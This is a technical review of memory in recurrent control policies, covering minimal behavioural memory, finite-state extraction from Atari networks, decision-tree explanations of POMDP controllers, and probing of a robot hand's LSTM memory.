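Each cue has two equally likely values, so there are four combinations. A memory that distinguishes four equally likely cases holds 2 bits, and one that distinguishes two holds 1 bit.

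| Phase | Cue that the current action depends on | What the memory must hold | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wait | neither | side and slot | 2 |
| Start of the grasp | side | side and slot | 2 |
| Second wait | neither | slot | 1 |
| Start of the placement | slot | slot | 1 |
| Afterwards | neither | nothing | 0 |

The arm has to remember the cues during both waits only because it will need them later and won't see them again. Its actions during the waits require no memory. If the slot cue reappeared just before the placement, the arm would not have to remember it during either wait.

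For some controllers, it is enough to define a good memory by how much it helps predict the current action. *Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the best memory as the one that adds the most information about the current action beyond what the current observation provides. The paper's robot policy selects its memory again at each step from stored pieces of images covering the whole episode, so it can ignore a cue during a wait and retrieve it afterwards. A recurrent network carries forward only its memory state, so it cannot recover information it has dropped.

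### Histories that can share a memory state

A controller may take the same action after two histories and still need different memory states for them. In the tiger problem with 65% reliable listening, the controller listens after both (left, left) and (right, left). But three more lefts would bring the first history to a lead of five, at which the controller opens a door, and the second only to a lead of three. A controller that gave both histories the same memory state would then choose the wrong action after one of them.

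Li and colleagues turn this idea into a relation between histories, which they call behavioural memory compatibility. They define it backwards from the end of the task:

1. At the last step, two histories are compatible if they end in the same observation and the expert behaves the same way after both. If the expert chooses at random, this means the same probabilities for each action.
2. At any earlier step, they must again share the current observation and the expert's current behaviour. In addition, for every action and next observation that could follow both histories, the two extended histories must be compatible.

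At the placement, histories with different slot cues require different actions, so they are incompatible. They are also incompatible during the second wait, even though they require the same action then, because both can continue through the same uneventful wait to the placement. Histories that differ only in the grasp side are compatible by the second wait, because the grasp is over. During the first wait, histories that differ in either cue will require different actions later, so there are four groups of histories and the arm's controller needs at least 2 bits to distinguish them.

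Under the second rule, only continuations that could follow *both* histories matter. If the slot cue is about to reappear, a history with the first slot and one with the second will be followed by different observations. They therefore have no continuation in common and cannot conflict, so they can share a memory state until the cue returns.

### The smallest possible memory

Compatibility is transitive if, whenever A is compatible with B and B with C, A is also compatible with C. Histories then fall into separate classes. Li and colleagues prove that, when this holds at every step, remembering the class is the least that an error-free recurrent controller can do:

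minimum memory at step t = H(Γ_t | O_t) ≥ H(G_t | O_t)

Here Γ_t is the compatibility class, O_t is the current observation, and G_t is the group of states that share this observation and the expert's current behaviour. H(X | O) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify X when O is known. During the arm's first wait, the left side of the inequality is 2 bits and the right side is zero.

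The proof considers two histories that end in the same observation and leave the controller's memory at the same value. The controller must act the same way after both. If the same events then follow both, its memory values will still match, and so will its actions. So if the controller makes no errors, the two histories must be compatible. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that a controller with finitely many memory values can sort the histories ending in any one observation into at most as many classes as it has memory values.

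The theorem also assumes that the history determines the expert's behaviour. This excludes a demonstrator with private information, such as a person who can see a cue that the robot's camera misses.

Compatibility between histories can fail to be transitive when the histories have different possible futures. Suppose histories A, B and C are equally likely and end in the same observation. A red light may follow A or C, and the expert would then turn left after A and right after C. Only a green light can follow B. B is compatible with both A and C because it shares no future with either, but A and C conflict. The controller therefore needs two memory states, and B can share one with either A or C. Either choice takes 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for storing all three histories separately.

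In such cases, Li and colleagues replace the classes with a "closed compatible state assignment", which divides histories into groups. Any two histories in a group are compatible, and they stay together after any continuation they share. The minimum memory is the lowest entropy that any such division achieves. A computer can search all the divisions only in small problems. For a larger family of corridor-navigation problems, they proved a lower limit and constructed a division that reached it.

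Two networks could both make no errors and still group B differently, so the task may not be the reason one of them has different memory states for B and C.

### Measuring a network's memory

To compare trained networks with these minimums, Li and colleagues built a network whose memory states they could count. At each step, it combines the previous memory, the new observation and the last action, then rounds the result to the nearest of a fixed number of codes, usually 16. The network carries only this code to the next step. Training rewards it for matching the expert and penalises it for using more bits than it needs.

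A low bit count alone proves little, since a network that retains no information has a count of zero. Li and colleagues therefore counted a training run as successful only if the code and the current observation together determined the compatibility class, and they compared bit counts only among successful runs.

On the two-cue task, networks came very close to the minimum when they were also trained to predict the expert's upcoming grasp and placement actions. All 32 runs in one set passed. The networks carried 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 after it, and completed the task in 96% to 100% of trials. The bit counts cover discrete choices, such as which side and which slot, but not the information needed for fine control of the arm.

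### A hidden mass that never changes the choice

In another task, the object has one of M possible masses, with M ranging from 4 to 512. An early probe identifies the mass, and a separate cue indicates the slot shortly before placement. The mass affects the arm's dynamics and later observations, because a heavier load makes the arm sag, but it never changes which action the expert chooses. The minimum memory needed during the grasp is therefore zero bits for any M.

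Networks trained only to imitate, with the usual penalty on bits, learned this solution. All eight runs passed at every M. Memory held at most 0.10 bits during the grasp, and at most 0.04 bits about the mass.

Li and colleagues compared them with networks that also had to identify the mass from the same memory. Robot controllers often identify hidden physical parameters so that they can adapt their movements. The comparison networks had larger sets of codes, up to 1,024, so that they had room to encode the mass.

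| Possible masses | Imitation only: bits during the grasp | Imitation only: task success | With identification: bits during the grasp | With identification: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 91% | 2.25 | 79% |
| 32 | 0.06 | 98% | 5.22 | 16% |
| 128 | 0.03 | 99% | 6.84 | 17% |
| 512 | 0.03 | 99% | 8.71 | 19% |

The identifying networks did poorly because they used one memory both to store the mass and to choose actions. When Li and colleagues gave them a second memory for the mass, which the action-choosing part of the network could not read, the success rate rose to between 90% and 97%. The second memory held 4.1 to 6.0 bits, so storing the mass was not itself the problem.

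Because a zero-bit requirement could be a special case, another experiment used a task with a nonzero one. A display shows a number from a range of up to 512 values. The expert chooses one of four grasps according to the quarter of the range in which the number falls, and one of two slots according to the half. The minimum requirement before the grasp is 2 bits for every size of range, and successful imitators stayed close to it. If the numbers run from 0 to 511, displays of 130 and 250 lead to the same grasp, while 250 and 260 lead to different ones. The grasps differ in the second case because the numbers fall in different quarters, and giving their exact values would add nothing to that explanation.

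### Memory for predicting the world

Older research concerns how much of a history is needed to predict what comes next. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh describe the state of a system as a list of predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. The list is adequate when it determines the prediction for every other test.

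The example has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would run off the end. The "reset" action moves it to the far right and returns a 1 if it was already there, or a 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to return a 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. A predictive state has to keep track of this probability. But an expert that chose between floating and resetting by tossing a coin would need no memory, because its choice would not depend on the history.

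Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, present the same idea as a table with a row for every history, a column for every test and a prediction in each cell. Two histories with different rows need different states, even if the difference concerns an observation that no one will act on. In the related theory of causal states, *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* likewise defines two histories as equivalent if and only if they give the same probabilities for all futures. Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that these states are the smallest memory sufficient for prediction. This minimum depends on the process being predicted, whereas Li and colleagues' minimum depends on how one expert acts in it.

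A predictive state has to retain information about the hidden mass because the mass affects how far the arm will sag. A belief over the possible masses retains this information too. But the behavioural minimum is zero, meaning the controller needs no information about the mass to choose the right actions. Two histories can therefore lead to very different beliefs and still call for the same actions for the rest of the task.

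Li and colleagues found the same separation in a corridor where a hidden drift pushes the controller sideways but doesn't affect the expert's choices. A network trained to predict future observations and actions kept 0.85 bits of information about the drift, while one trained to predict only future actions kept 0.01 bits.

There is evidence that networks trained by reward also discard irrelevant information. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) examined recurrent networks that learned to estimate the long-run reward of each action. During training, their hidden states came to carry more information about beliefs relevant to good control and less about irrelevant ones.

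### What a difference in memory explains

Suppose one run begins with cues for the left side and the first slot, and another with cues for the right side and the second slot. When the arm grasps, its memory states in the two runs differ in both side and slot, but only the side cue explains why the grasps differ. Under Miller's conditions, the slot cue is not even a partial cause of either grasp, because changing it would not change the grasp. Only the slot cue explains why the later placements differ.

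In the network with two memories, the second memory usually holds different codes after a light object and a heavy one, so a probe trained to predict the mass from those codes would probably succeed. But the second memory can't explain why the arm chose different slots, because the part of the network that chooses actions has no access to it.

Even a memory that the policy uses can hold distinctions that its choices don't require. In other runs of the two-cue task, Li and colleagues added a temporary training goal of predicting the expert's action at a random later step, instead of singling out the grasp and the placement. When they kept this goal until the end of training, the networks carried 2.14 bits during the second wait, although only 1 bit was required. Very little of the excess was the old side cue. About half a bit concerned the object's starting position, which helps predict the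 arm's movements because it affects their exact path. When they removed the variation in starting position and retrained the networks, the excess fell from 1.16 bits to 0.23. Phasing out the extra goal before the end of training had a similar effect.

Networks also kept information they no longer needed. In a standard memory test, the controller sees a string of bits and, after a delay, learns which one it must repeat. From then on, it needs only that bit. Successful networks that had seen three bits still held 2.69 bits of information on average.

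Finding a variable in memory shows at most that it could influence the action. To test whether it does, an investigator can change the stored value, or copy the memory state from one run into another, and see whether the action changes accordingly.

### Cues lost during long delays

The theorem gives the size of an adequate memory but does not guarantee that training will find one. On the standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 runs that had to remember two or three bits passed. In a maze task, the controller sees a cue at the start and must turn accordingly at the end of a corridor. Training networks to also predict a random later action led to success in all eight runs at 10 steps, five at 50 and none at 100. An ordinary recurrent network with a memory of 128 continuous numbers succeeded in seven of eight runs at 100 steps, so the task was learnable.

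With camera input and a wait of 20 steps, only one of 16 plainly trained networks passed the memory check. These networks nearly always grasped from the correct side, because they used that cue soon after seeing it, but they chose the correct slot only 56% of the time, little better than guessing. With the temporary prediction goal, 13 of 16 passed, and the correct-slot rate rose to 89%. If a network that failed the check chooses different slots after two histories with different slot cues, the cue probably isn't the reason, although it would be for the expert.

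A network with an adequate memory can still choose wrongly if it gathers poor evidence. In a further task, the arm has to lift an object to judge its weight, put it down, and later grasp it from a side that depends on the weight. With suitable training, all eight networks had an adequate memory when they followed the expert's recorded movements. When they controlled the arm themselves, they chose the correct one of four sides only 30% of the time. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, the network had lifted the object so imprecisely that the arm never gave a clear indication of the weight. When the scripted expert did the weighing and the networks took over afterwards, they chose correctly 99% of the time.

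### Information outside the measured memory

All these bit counts depend on the code being the only way the past can affect the action. Li and colleagues found several other ways.

One problem was a second memory inside the network. When an ordinary recurrent state persisted alongside the code, the code appeared to hold only 1.06 of the 2 bits the task requires during the first wait, because the unmeasured state held the rest. A network that can look back over its whole history poses a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained small networks to copy the internal state of such a network at each step, and at most two of eight runs passed in any setting. Their explanation is that this state serves the current action and need not contain a cue that the network can look up later. An investigator who examined that state during a wait might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the cue.

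The arm's own body also carried information about the cue. One policy held its gripper in slightly different positions depending on the slot it was going to use. The gap between the two positions grew from 0.04 to 2.07 centimetres as the arm carried the object, so the current observation came to reveal the slot. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) found that reinforcement-learning agents came to use the trails they left behind them as a form of memory, even though no training goal rewarded this. But a trace in the body, like a trace in the network, does not prove that the trace influences the choice. Another of Li and colleagues' policies held its arm in positions 5.7 centimetres apart for the two slots and still chose between them at chance.

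The environment can also reveal the answer. In the first version of the weighing task, heavier objects ended up a few millimetres further forward when the arm put them down. A classifier could tell the four weights apart with 88.5% accuracy from observations during the wait, so the networks did not need to remember anything. Li and colleagues added a fixture that returned the object to a standard position, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. In the first set of camera recordings, each picture was one step late, so it showed the start of the movement the network was supposed to choose. This error became apparent when the networks predicted the placement perfectly with nothing in memory.

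Such leaks are hard to detect from performance because they improve it. Li and colleagues deliberately shifted the observed height of the held object by up to 8 millimetres depending on which slot was correct, and success on the two-cue task rose from 59% to 96%. Their preset rule flagged any network that chose the correct slot while holding too few bits, but it flagged only one of 96 runs because the codes were often full of other information. A rule devised afterwards, which looked for correct placements without the slot in memory, flagged 11 of 15 correct networks at a shift of 2 millimetres but only 4 of 16 at 8 millimetres. With the larger shift, the networks could copy the leaked answer into memory during the wait and so appear to have remembered it. A more direct check is to train a classifier to predict the cue from the observations alone, at steps where they should reveal nothing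 about it.

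## Atari players turned into finite-state machines

Li and colleagues could count their networks' memory states because they built the networks to round their memory to a small set of codes. Most recurrent controllers instead store their memory as a list of continuous numbers, which almost never takes exactly the same values twice. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) presents a method for converting a trained network of this kind into a finite-state machine. The machine has a limited number of memory states and a table of the moves between them, so an investigator can run two histories through it and look for the step at which they lead to different states.

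Koul and colleagues started from a trained network whose memory had no stated meaning and turned it into a Moore machine, in which each state has one action attached. The machine receives an observation, looks up the next state in its table and performs that state's action. The plan graph for the tiger problem works in much the same way, but Kaelbling and colleagues computed it from a known model of the problem.

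### Rounding the memory of a trained network

The method uses small networks called quantized bottlenecks. Each learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, where every unit can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. A 64-unit layer has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes, but a running policy uses a few thousand at most.

The conversion has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy many times, recording its memory state and the features it computes from each observation. For Atari games, Koul and colleagues mixed in random actions to make the recordings more varied.
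2. Train one bottleneck to reproduce the memory states and another to reproduce the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that the memory and the features pass through rounded codes at every step.
4. If the rounding has changed the policy's behaviour, fine-tune the combined network to match the original network's probabilities for each action.
5. Run the result and record every transition, which consists of the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action. Enter the transitions in a table.
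6. Minimise the machine by merging states that the table gives no reason to keep apart, and observations that have identical effects.

Rounding makes a network hard to train because a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope that training relies on is usually zero. Koul and colleagues used a standard method, the straight-through estimator, which computes the slope as if rounding had left the value unchanged. They could not train high-scoring Atari players with rounded memory from scratch, so they converted networks that were already trained.

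### Known machines, then Atari

They first tried tasks for which they knew the correct finite-state machine. In one family of tasks, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the controller must choose the action that matches the mode. In Amnesia, the current observation reveals the mode. In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the controller has to count steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when the mode begins, so the controller has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

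Koul and colleagues converted a network for each version, using four combinations of bottleneck sizes. In 11 of the 12 conversions, the minimised machine exactly matched the known one. Only Tracker with the smallest bottlenecks differed, producing 50 states instead of 10, with 98% accuracy. On seven standard problems of recognising patterns in binary strings, the larger bottleneck recovered the known machine for six. The network for the seventh made occasional errors even before conversion.

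For six Atari games, nobody knew what the machines should look like. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after minimising | Observation symbols after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
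| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The machine for Bowling has a single observation symbol, so nothing on the screen can affect what it does. It plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. The Freeway machine always moves up. In the three-state Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the latest screen alone determines the action. The structure of each machine therefore limits which differences between two histories can change its action. The Bowling machine, for example, can act differently on two occasions only if a different number of steps has passed.

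### What minimising hides

Three years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues reported in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021) that they had found it very difficult to learn more than this from minimised machines. Screens a person would consider quite different all led to the same state. In the minimised machine for Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one state's outgoing branches included a screen from early in the game with many rewards left, one with a ghost close by, and one from near the end.

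Gaps in the transition table help explain this. One Pong machine had 384 states and 369 observation symbols before minimising, which gives a table of about 142,000 cells, and a policy playing a deterministic game visits few of them. The minimising algorithm, from 1959, is designed for tables with gaps. It can merge two states with the same action unless an observation recorded after both leads to a conflict. As with the robot arm's histories, states that share no continuation cannot conflict.

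Merging states can even reverse whether a machine appears to use the screen. Danesh and colleagues call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. Another of their Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points, so it followed a single fixed path. After minimising, it had three states, all of them decision points. Both machines fit the recorded games, because in a deterministic game played the same way each time, the screen and the step count carry the same information. Finding that a Pong policy needs no memory therefore doesn't show that the network didn't use its memory.

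Danesh and colleagues kept the large machine and simplified only its drawing, so its behaviour did not change. They replaced each run of states without a decision point with a single arrow marked with the run's length. They also unrolled loops that the policy goes round only once per visit, merged parallel arrows between the same two states, and collapsed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The states that remain in the drawing are the decision points.

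To see what in the observation decides the branch, they take one screen from each branch, o₁ and o₂, and find the units of the observation code that differ between them. For each such unit f, they divide the difference among the pixels:

Σ Sᵢ(o₁, o₂) = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

Here f is the unit's value just before rounding, and Sᵢ is the share of the difference due to pixel i. The method adapts integrated gradients, which normally compares an image with a blank one. Averaging the sizes of the shares over all the differing units gives a map of the pixels that matter most to the choice of branch.

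### An odd and an even round of Pong

The Pong policy wins every point with much the same "kill shot", but the rounds are not identical. After the reductions, the 384-state machine has one decision point, a state labelled S197. The policy enters S197 once per round and leaves by one of three loops, each ending in another won point.

Danesh and colleagues compared two almost identical screens, one that led to the loop through state S275 and one that led to the loop through S352. The attention map highlighted the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. On close inspection, the ball's appearance and position differed very slightly between the screens. The researchers traced this difference to the game, which starts the ball in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

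The difference seemed to have no strategic value, so the researchers tested this with a method they call functional pruning. They remove one branch at a decision point, starting with the one the policy takes least often, and send the machine down the most frequent branch instead. If the score doesn't drop, they leave the branch out. In Pong, the ball's position had determined which loop the policy took. Pruning left only the loop through S275, and the policy still scored 21, so it hadn't needed the choice.

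In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. Space Invaders had started with up to 102 and Seaquest with up to 46. Stronger players gave the same result. A policy trained with a newer algorithm, R2D2, scored more than 380,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original, and pruning removed all of its decision points too.

Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic game can always be played from a fixed list of actions. Pruning therefore shows only that these policies could play without seeing the screen when the game never varies. Observations did matter in three control tasks with some randomness. In one machine for landing a spacecraft, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points. In a machine for balancing a pole on a cart, it left two, which were easy to understand. One state pushes left and the other pushes right, and the machine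 switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold.

### Finding the step where two runs part

In a machine without randomness, the next state depends only on the present state and the observation. If two runs are in the same state at one step and in different states at the next, the observation in between must have differed, and nothing earlier can be responsible. To explain why two runs ended in different actions, an investigator can therefore:

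1. run both histories through the machine and write the memory states side by side;
2. find the first step where the states differ, or, if the runs later rejoin, the first difference after the last state they shared;
3. read off the two observations at that step;
4. follow both branches to the actions in question.

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a small machine for a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The maze has a corridor along the top and three passages leading down from it, with the cheese at the bottom of the middle one. The mouse sees only which sides of its cell are open, and each pattern of openings has a colour. Cells in the passages are blue, the top left corner is green, the top right corner is cyan, and the junction above the middle passage is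 white. The two cells between the junction and the corners are both yellow.

The controller is a Mealy machine with two memory states, called nodes. Each node specifies an action for each observation, instead of a single action. In node 0, the mouse goes up on blue and left on yellow or cyan. When the mouse sees green or white, the controller switches to node 1, where the mouse goes right on green or yellow and down on white or blue.

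Suppose that one run starts at the top of the left passage and another at the top of the right passage.

| Step | Left run: observation | Node | Action | Right run: observation | Node | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | 0 | up | blue | 0 | up |
| 2 | green | 1 | right | cyan | 0 | left |
| 3 | yellow | 1 | right | yellow | 0 | left |

At the third step the mouse sees yellow in both runs, but it goes right in one and left in the other. The controller enters different nodes at step 2, when the mouse sees green in one run and cyan in the other. The moves at step 2 also differ, but they don't cause the split, because the choice of node depends only on what the mouse sees. The mouse goes right in one run because it passed the left corner, and left in the other because it passed the right corner. This is also a good reason to act differently, since the corner reveals the hidden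 variable, which is which of the two yellow cells the mouse is in. Swapping the nodes at step 3 would swap the actions. Patching a neural network is the same kind of test.

In Pong, the procedure leads to S197 and the ball's starting position. The answer for the maze has the same form, and only the pruning test shows which of the two differences was useful.

The procedure depends on how finely the machine divides histories into states. The minimised Pong machine has three states, one for each action, so two runs enter different states only when their actions differ, and the search goes no further back than the latest screen. In an unminimised machine, two runs can enter different states without any effect on their later actions. The Tracker machines had up to 91 states before minimising, for a task that needs 10, so many pairs of states would never have led to different actions. An investigator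 who finds two runs entering different states should therefore check that swapping those states changes the later action. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build machines from the logs of language-model agents by merging all histories that end in the same activity, such as a search or an edit, so two runs with the same latest activity are always in the same state, whatever happened before.

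### How closely the machine follows the network

The machine explains the network's behaviour only if the network does the same thing for the same reason. Koul and colleagues judged their Atari machines mainly by score, which is weak evidence of this. Bewley warns in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* that imitating a controller faithfully and doing its task well are different goals, and that pursuing one can harm the other. For example, the pruned Pong machine scores 21, like the network, but takes the same loop in every round. A better measure is how often the machine and the network choose the same action after the same history.

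Fine-tuning also changes the network that the machine is supposed to explain. In Breakout, inserting the bottlenecks cut the score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning raised it to only about half of the original. Most of the remaining loss occurred because the converted policy never pressed the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, which is a rare event.

Current methods often leave the network intact and train a separate controller to imitate it. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent policy on a known POMDP, record its observations and actions, and fit a finite-state controller to the recordings. They list three weaknesses in the 2018 design: the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the number of rounded units, the memory cannot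 change at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradient estimates. Their replacement uses a number of memory states chosen in advance and learns the probability of moving to each one.

The resulting controllers are very small. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network reached its goal with a probability of about 0.61, and a controller with three memory states managed 0.58. A program can compute the controller's probability exactly from the model, while the network's is an estimate from simulations. The controller fell further behind the network in a problem where it had to handle thousands of variants of the environment, and the gap grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network carry continuous memory, it matched the original, so the limit on memory had caused the gap.

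A controller fitted only to the network's actions is less useful for explaining why one pair of runs diverged. Its memory states only have to reproduce those actions, so its two runs may diverge at a different step than the network's, or because of a different observation. Its memory can also change at random, so two runs can diverge even after identical observations.

Another way to avoid a mismatch is to give the policy a discrete memory from the start. *Remember what you did?* (2026) does this for a robot that handles objects. The policy rounds its memory to the nearest entry in a learned list, and the part that chooses actions receives no other information about the history. The policy generalised worse when this part received the unrounded memory instead.

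### Histories that were not in the recordings

The transition table is built only from the recorded runs. A new history may lead to a combination of state and observation that never occurred in those runs, and the table then has no next state for it.

Whether this matters depends on what the network has learned. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) repeatedly extracted a finite-state machine from a recurrent network as it learned to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Two memory states are enough for this task. The network trained on every string of up to ten digits. At first, the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string, which didn't specify how to handle an eleventh digit. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The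 network then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 digits. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states led to the same outputs for every possible future input.

A machine that closes in this way can follow any history. In Atari games with added randomness, Danesh and colleagues found something closer to the tree, with most states appearing in only one game. They suggest that their rounding may be inadequate, or that the network stores many nearly fixed action patterns and follows whichever is closest to its input. Either way, two runs of a random game would diverge early and share few states afterwards, and the machine would do little to help find which difference mattered.

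Filling in missing table entries automatically can be worse than leaving them blank. The maze controller's table for node 1 has no row for cyan, because the mouse never sees cyan in that node. Azeem and colleagues also express each node's rule as a decision tree, which produces an output for any input. Given the openings of the cyan corner, the tree for node 1 outputs "down", a decision that isn't in the original policy and would take the mouse into the wrong passage.

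### Giving the states a meaning

Knowing that two runs diverged between states S275 and S352 explains little until someone works out what those states represent. Koul and colleagues did not attempt this for their Atari machines. The maze is easier to interpret because its observations have named parts, such as "can go left", and Azeem and colleagues use these names.

They replace a finite-state controller's tables with decision trees, one for the actions in each node and one for the switches between nodes. A tree tests one named feature at a time and leaves out features that make no difference. In the maze, no tree tests whether the mouse can go up. On one set of test problems, the trees for switching were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for actions were 1.7 times smaller. On a second set, whose controllers came from the method in *Learning Explainable and Better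 Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the factors were 5.5 and 1.7. The trees keep the original controller's behaviour in every situation that can arise.

In the longer version of the paper, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) examine whether a person can understand the result. In one case, a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel. The controller's tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for switches between nodes. The trees reduce the first node's rule to a repeating pattern: go south, go east, go north to a wall, then go west to a wall. A person still had to work out that the rover was circling back to its corner to refuel until it happened to reach a second fuel station. Refuelling there switches the node, and the rover then heads south and east to its goal.

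Azeem and colleagues say that the sentences read off the trees are complete but are not an intuitive explanation, and that they had to work out the explanation by hand in every case. They judged for themselves when a policy became clear and did not test other readers. In a model of treatment for heart disease, the first node was readable. It orders an electrocardiogram, then further tests or medication, and moves to an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes choose between treatments at random with certain probabilities, and Azeem and colleagues found these hard to interpret even as trees.

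Their controllers come from planning programs with a full model of the problem, so named features were available from the start. An Atari network receives pixels, so a tree built on its rounded observation codes would split on unnamed units.

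## A robot hand and a blind navigator, whose memories were probed

After converting a network to a finite-state machine, an investigator still has to work out what the states mean. Probing instead tests whether a small model can predict a chosen variable, such as an object's size, from the network's memory state. Two studies, from 2019 and 2023, probed controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Both also interfered with the controllers' memories, which helps show how much a probe can explain.

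### How a probe works

Training and testing a probe takes three steps:

1. Run the trained controller in many simulated environments where the variable has different values, and record the memory state at chosen steps. The simulator supplies the true value each time.
2. Leave the controller unchanged and train a small model to predict the value from the memory state.
3. Test this model on new environments and compare its score with that of a guess.

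The simplest probe is linear: it multiplies each number in the memory by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A larger probe can find more, but it may compute the answer itself from partial information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check called selectivity, in which researchers also train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary answers and subtract that score from its score on the real task.

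The main objection to probes is that a network may not use the information they find. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units that compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. It outputs the second unit's value. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to 500 would leave the output at 9.

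The same thing happens in trained networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which removing a readable property from a language model's internal state did not always hurt its performance much. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network's state that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

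A low score is ambiguous too. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) probes the memory of a drone's controller after something else has briefly flown the drone. A probe trained on normal flights may do worse after the interruption because the memory has lost information or now encodes the same information differently. The researchers therefore also fit a new probe to the interrupted flights.

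*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes much the same position.

### The hand and the cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used a five-fingered hand from the Shadow Robot Company to solve the cube. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, and a learned policy moved the fingers. OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, where the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and many other properties varied from one environment to the next. The policy never received these values. It had a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network whose memory state consists of two lists of numbers. On the real hand,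 the best policy completed enough moves to solve a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials.

The probe was a network with one layer of 64 units. It received the sum of the two lists and predicted whether a property of the cube was above or below its average. At the start of a run, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass.

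A second probe divided the possible sizes into eight equal ranges, each about 2 millimetres wide. Guessing among eight ranges leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty in the probe's predictions fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and later levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. Akkaya and colleagues concluded that the policy stores only the information needed to act well. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the figure measures how spread out one probe's predictions were, and a better probe might have found more information.

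They suggest that the mass probe did poorly because mass matters less than size when turning a face of the cube. They support this with another policy, which turned a plain block by tossing it and stored more about the block's mass. Their explanation would also fit the robot arm whose memory left out a mass that didn't affect its choices. But mass may also be harder to infer from handling the cube, or the memory may encode it in a form that the probe couldn't read.

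### Disturbing the hand's memory and its world

Akkaya and colleagues then tested whether the policy was learning about its environment during a run. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Without disturbance, the first flip was the slowest, and the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. In other trials, the researchers disturbed the hand in one of three ways after the 10th and 30th flips.

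| Disturbance | Environment | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the memory | unchanged | erased | Flips slowed sharply, then sped up again. Failures stayed close to zero. |
| Resample the dynamics | new physical properties | kept | Flips slowed, then sped up again. Failures were more common than after a reset. |
| Break a random joint | one joint stopped moving | kept | Failures jumped, then gradually declined. |

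The reset showed that the policy's speed depended on its memory, which the probes could not show. The cube and the hand were the same before and after, so the slowdown must have come from the lost information. But a reset erases the whole memory, so it cannot show that the policy was using the cube's size in particular.

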